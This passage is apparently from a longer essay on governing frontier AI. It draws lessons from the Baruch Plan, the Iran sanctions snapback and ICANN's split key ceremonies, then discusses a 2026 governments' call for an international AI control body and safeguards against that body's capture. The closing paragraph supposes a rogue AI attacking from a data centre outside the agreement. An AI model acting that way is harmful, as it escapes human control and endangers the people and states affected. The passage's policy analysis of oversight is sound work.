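The best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under shared control broke down over who could block a decision. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international atomic authority to a new UN commission, in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan*. The authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, license the rest and inspect everything. The proposal was based partly on the view that inspection was feasible. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, the American planners had concluded that a country could hardly hide the whole process from mine to finished weapon.

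Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto the Council's actions, including any against itself. Baruch wanted violators to face "condign punishments", Time reported, with no veto to protect them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended in the report Baruch based his plan on. Acheson objected that the words would add nothing to a treaty and would probably wreck any chance of Soviet agreement. He had a point, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule.

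The other dispute was about who should disarm first. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let inspectors in and stop its own bomb programme while its rival was still armed. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed banning the making and use of atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, as Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The Americans would then have destroyed their weapons before anyone could check that nobody else was building any. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, says that neither side changed its position at all in six months.

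At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko argued that removing the veto violated the UN Charter. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it, and it had failed by early 1947.

The count helps explain why the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto. Ten of the twelve members sided with the United States, so majority rule would have looked to Soviet leaders like American rule. Similarly, if Y expects four of seven people to vote with X, X can't reassure Y by pointing out that all seven have to be consulted.

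A better voting rule might not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The first Soviet reactor started up within days of the commission's vote, and the country tested a bomb in 1949. A government determined to have its own weapon can always find a clause to object to. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence that the veto and the order of disarmament are hard problems, but weaker evidence that they can't be solved.

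Later negotiators got around the veto by changing what happens when nobody agrees. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participating state could report a serious violation. The Security Council's old sanctions would then return unless it voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could block continued relief but couldn't stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China couldn't block the decision, but they declared it invalid and refused to recognise it, and the procedure couldn't make them carry it out. The deal also applied to Iran, which has no veto, and a permanent member might not have signed such a deal about itself.

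### How the internet shares a key

Some forms of split authority have worked for years. The domain name system is the internet's address book. Since 2010 its top level, the root, has carried digital signatures that let computers detect forged entries. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, keeps the master signing key in tamper-resistant machines at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony".

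Each site has seven volunteers from the wider internet community, who each hold the key to a box containing a smart card. The machine needs three of the cards to sign anything. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so neither group can use the machine alone. Everyone follows a published script, and anyone can watch online. Another seven people hold pieces of a backup, and any five of them can restore it.

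The volunteers also don't decide what goes into the address book. ICANN's staff check requested changes, and the company Verisign produces and distributes the file, so someone who bribed three volunteers would gain very little.

The system has coped with some odd failures. In February 2020 a locksmith had to drill into a safe that wouldn't open, which delayed the ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic stopped most volunteers from travelling, so some sent their keys to the staff and watched by video. That weakened the separation between volunteers and staff. The staff made up for some of the risk by signing enough material for nine months instead of three, so they could wait longer before the next ceremony.

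X and Y could copy much of this for routine work, such as changing the codes in the shutdown devices, but it is a poor model for an emergency. ICANN can cope with a stuck safe because staff prepare the signatures well in advance, and the volunteers have little reason to refuse. The holders in X and Y would have to decide within minutes on an action that could hurt one of their own countries.

### The Call for Control

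In September 2026 a group of governments suggested creating a body that could make some of these decisions for AI. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland led the effort, partly by text message. Canada's Mark Carney agreed to join within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). On 21 September the group published its statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026),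 but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

The Call makes three requests:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
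- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The proposed institution would take part in two of the four decisions. It could change the plan by setting standards, and it could check models against thresholds to help judge whether a danger exists. It could not give orders. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, where the states attending would decide what to do. The Call doesn't say who would choose the thresholds, how the members would vote or how a state could leave.

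That modesty probably made it easier to sign, but it didn't win over the two countries that matter most. The day after it was published, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would have nothing to do with what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). A day later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to ask the Security Council for "close to the opposite" (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

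China's absence is harder to explain, since it wants AI governed mainly through the UN. A week before the Call, its foreign ministry said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The Call addresses its third request to UN members, so China may object less to the idea than to joining a mostly Western list or being bound when the United States isn't.

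Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed that week's calls for coordination but thought they were too weak for such an urgent situation. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he asks every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous work (especially AI that improves itself), and shut companies that don't comply out of its market. Countries could do this without waiting for a new institution, but a small country that shut out the leading developers might hurt itself more than them.

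The version of the Paris Declaration in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Call, issued seven weeks earlier, among the efforts that laid the groundwork for the declaration. France, which was not part of the Call in September, signed the declaration. Nobody has yet created the institution.

### Refusers, and the power of those who agree

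A body that could order shutdowns would raise the fear that its members will use force against countries that refuse to take part, which was Yudkowsky's objection to Critch. It would also raise the fear that somebody will capture the body and use it to rule. The usual safeguards are a narrow scope, a requirement for several approvals, sunset clauses (under which powers expire on a set date unless the members renew them) and a right of appeal.

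A narrow scope may be the most valuable of these. In 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russian domains such as .ru from the root. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the system running and it had no authority to impose sanctions. If it had agreed, other governments would have had a strong reason to build their own domain name systems. But only a rule and ICANN's own judgement prevented the removal, and a physical limit is safer. A device that can cut the power but can't read data or run a model is of little use to someone who wants to take over the world, although it could still do a lot of damage.

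Requiring several approvals protects against one rogue member but not against a bloc, as the arithmetic above shows. Forethought's proposed AGI project has a similar weakness, since the United States could settle most matters alone.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 2001 the US Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date forces a debate and ends the power if nobody acts, but it could also remove a protection at a dangerous moment. The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) ties restrictions to the danger instead of a date. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. But somebody would have to decide when that point had been reached,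 and the two leading states would have an obvious interest in the answer.

Appeals matter most to people who have no vote. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, which froze his assets around the world. He had no UN court to appeal to and couldn't see the evidence. After the European Union's highest court ruled in his favour in 2008, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee that runs the list unanimously disagrees or one of its members refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012, after eleven years. An appeal against a data centre shutdown would have to be decided within hours, and the owner might value compensation for a mistaken shutdown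 more than a ruling.

Together these safeguards answer the fear of capture fairly well, provided that the members are real rivals and not allies of one country. Power over AI is already concentrated, so refusing to create a shared body doesn't keep it dispersed. President Lula of Brazil complained at the UN that a handful of technology companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries", and President Macron of France wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on a few private firms, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

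The safeguards do much less to limit the use of force against outsiders. Voting rules and expiry dates limit how members treat each other, but only the right of appeal and the coalition's narrow scope protect a country that never joined. Including both the United States and China would make this problem worse in one way, because few outsiders could resist the coalition and nobody could restrain it. If one of the two stayed out, the coalition couldn't force it to comply without risking war, as Acheson saw in 1946.

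The members would have to choose between coercing those who refuse to join and accepting a gap in what the agreement covers. They could limit the coercion by leaving small data centres alone and by trying trade restrictions before harsher measures. But if a rogue AI was attacking from a large data centre in a country outside the agreement, the members would have to either put up with the attack or use force, which would still be coercion whatever procedure they used to approve it.
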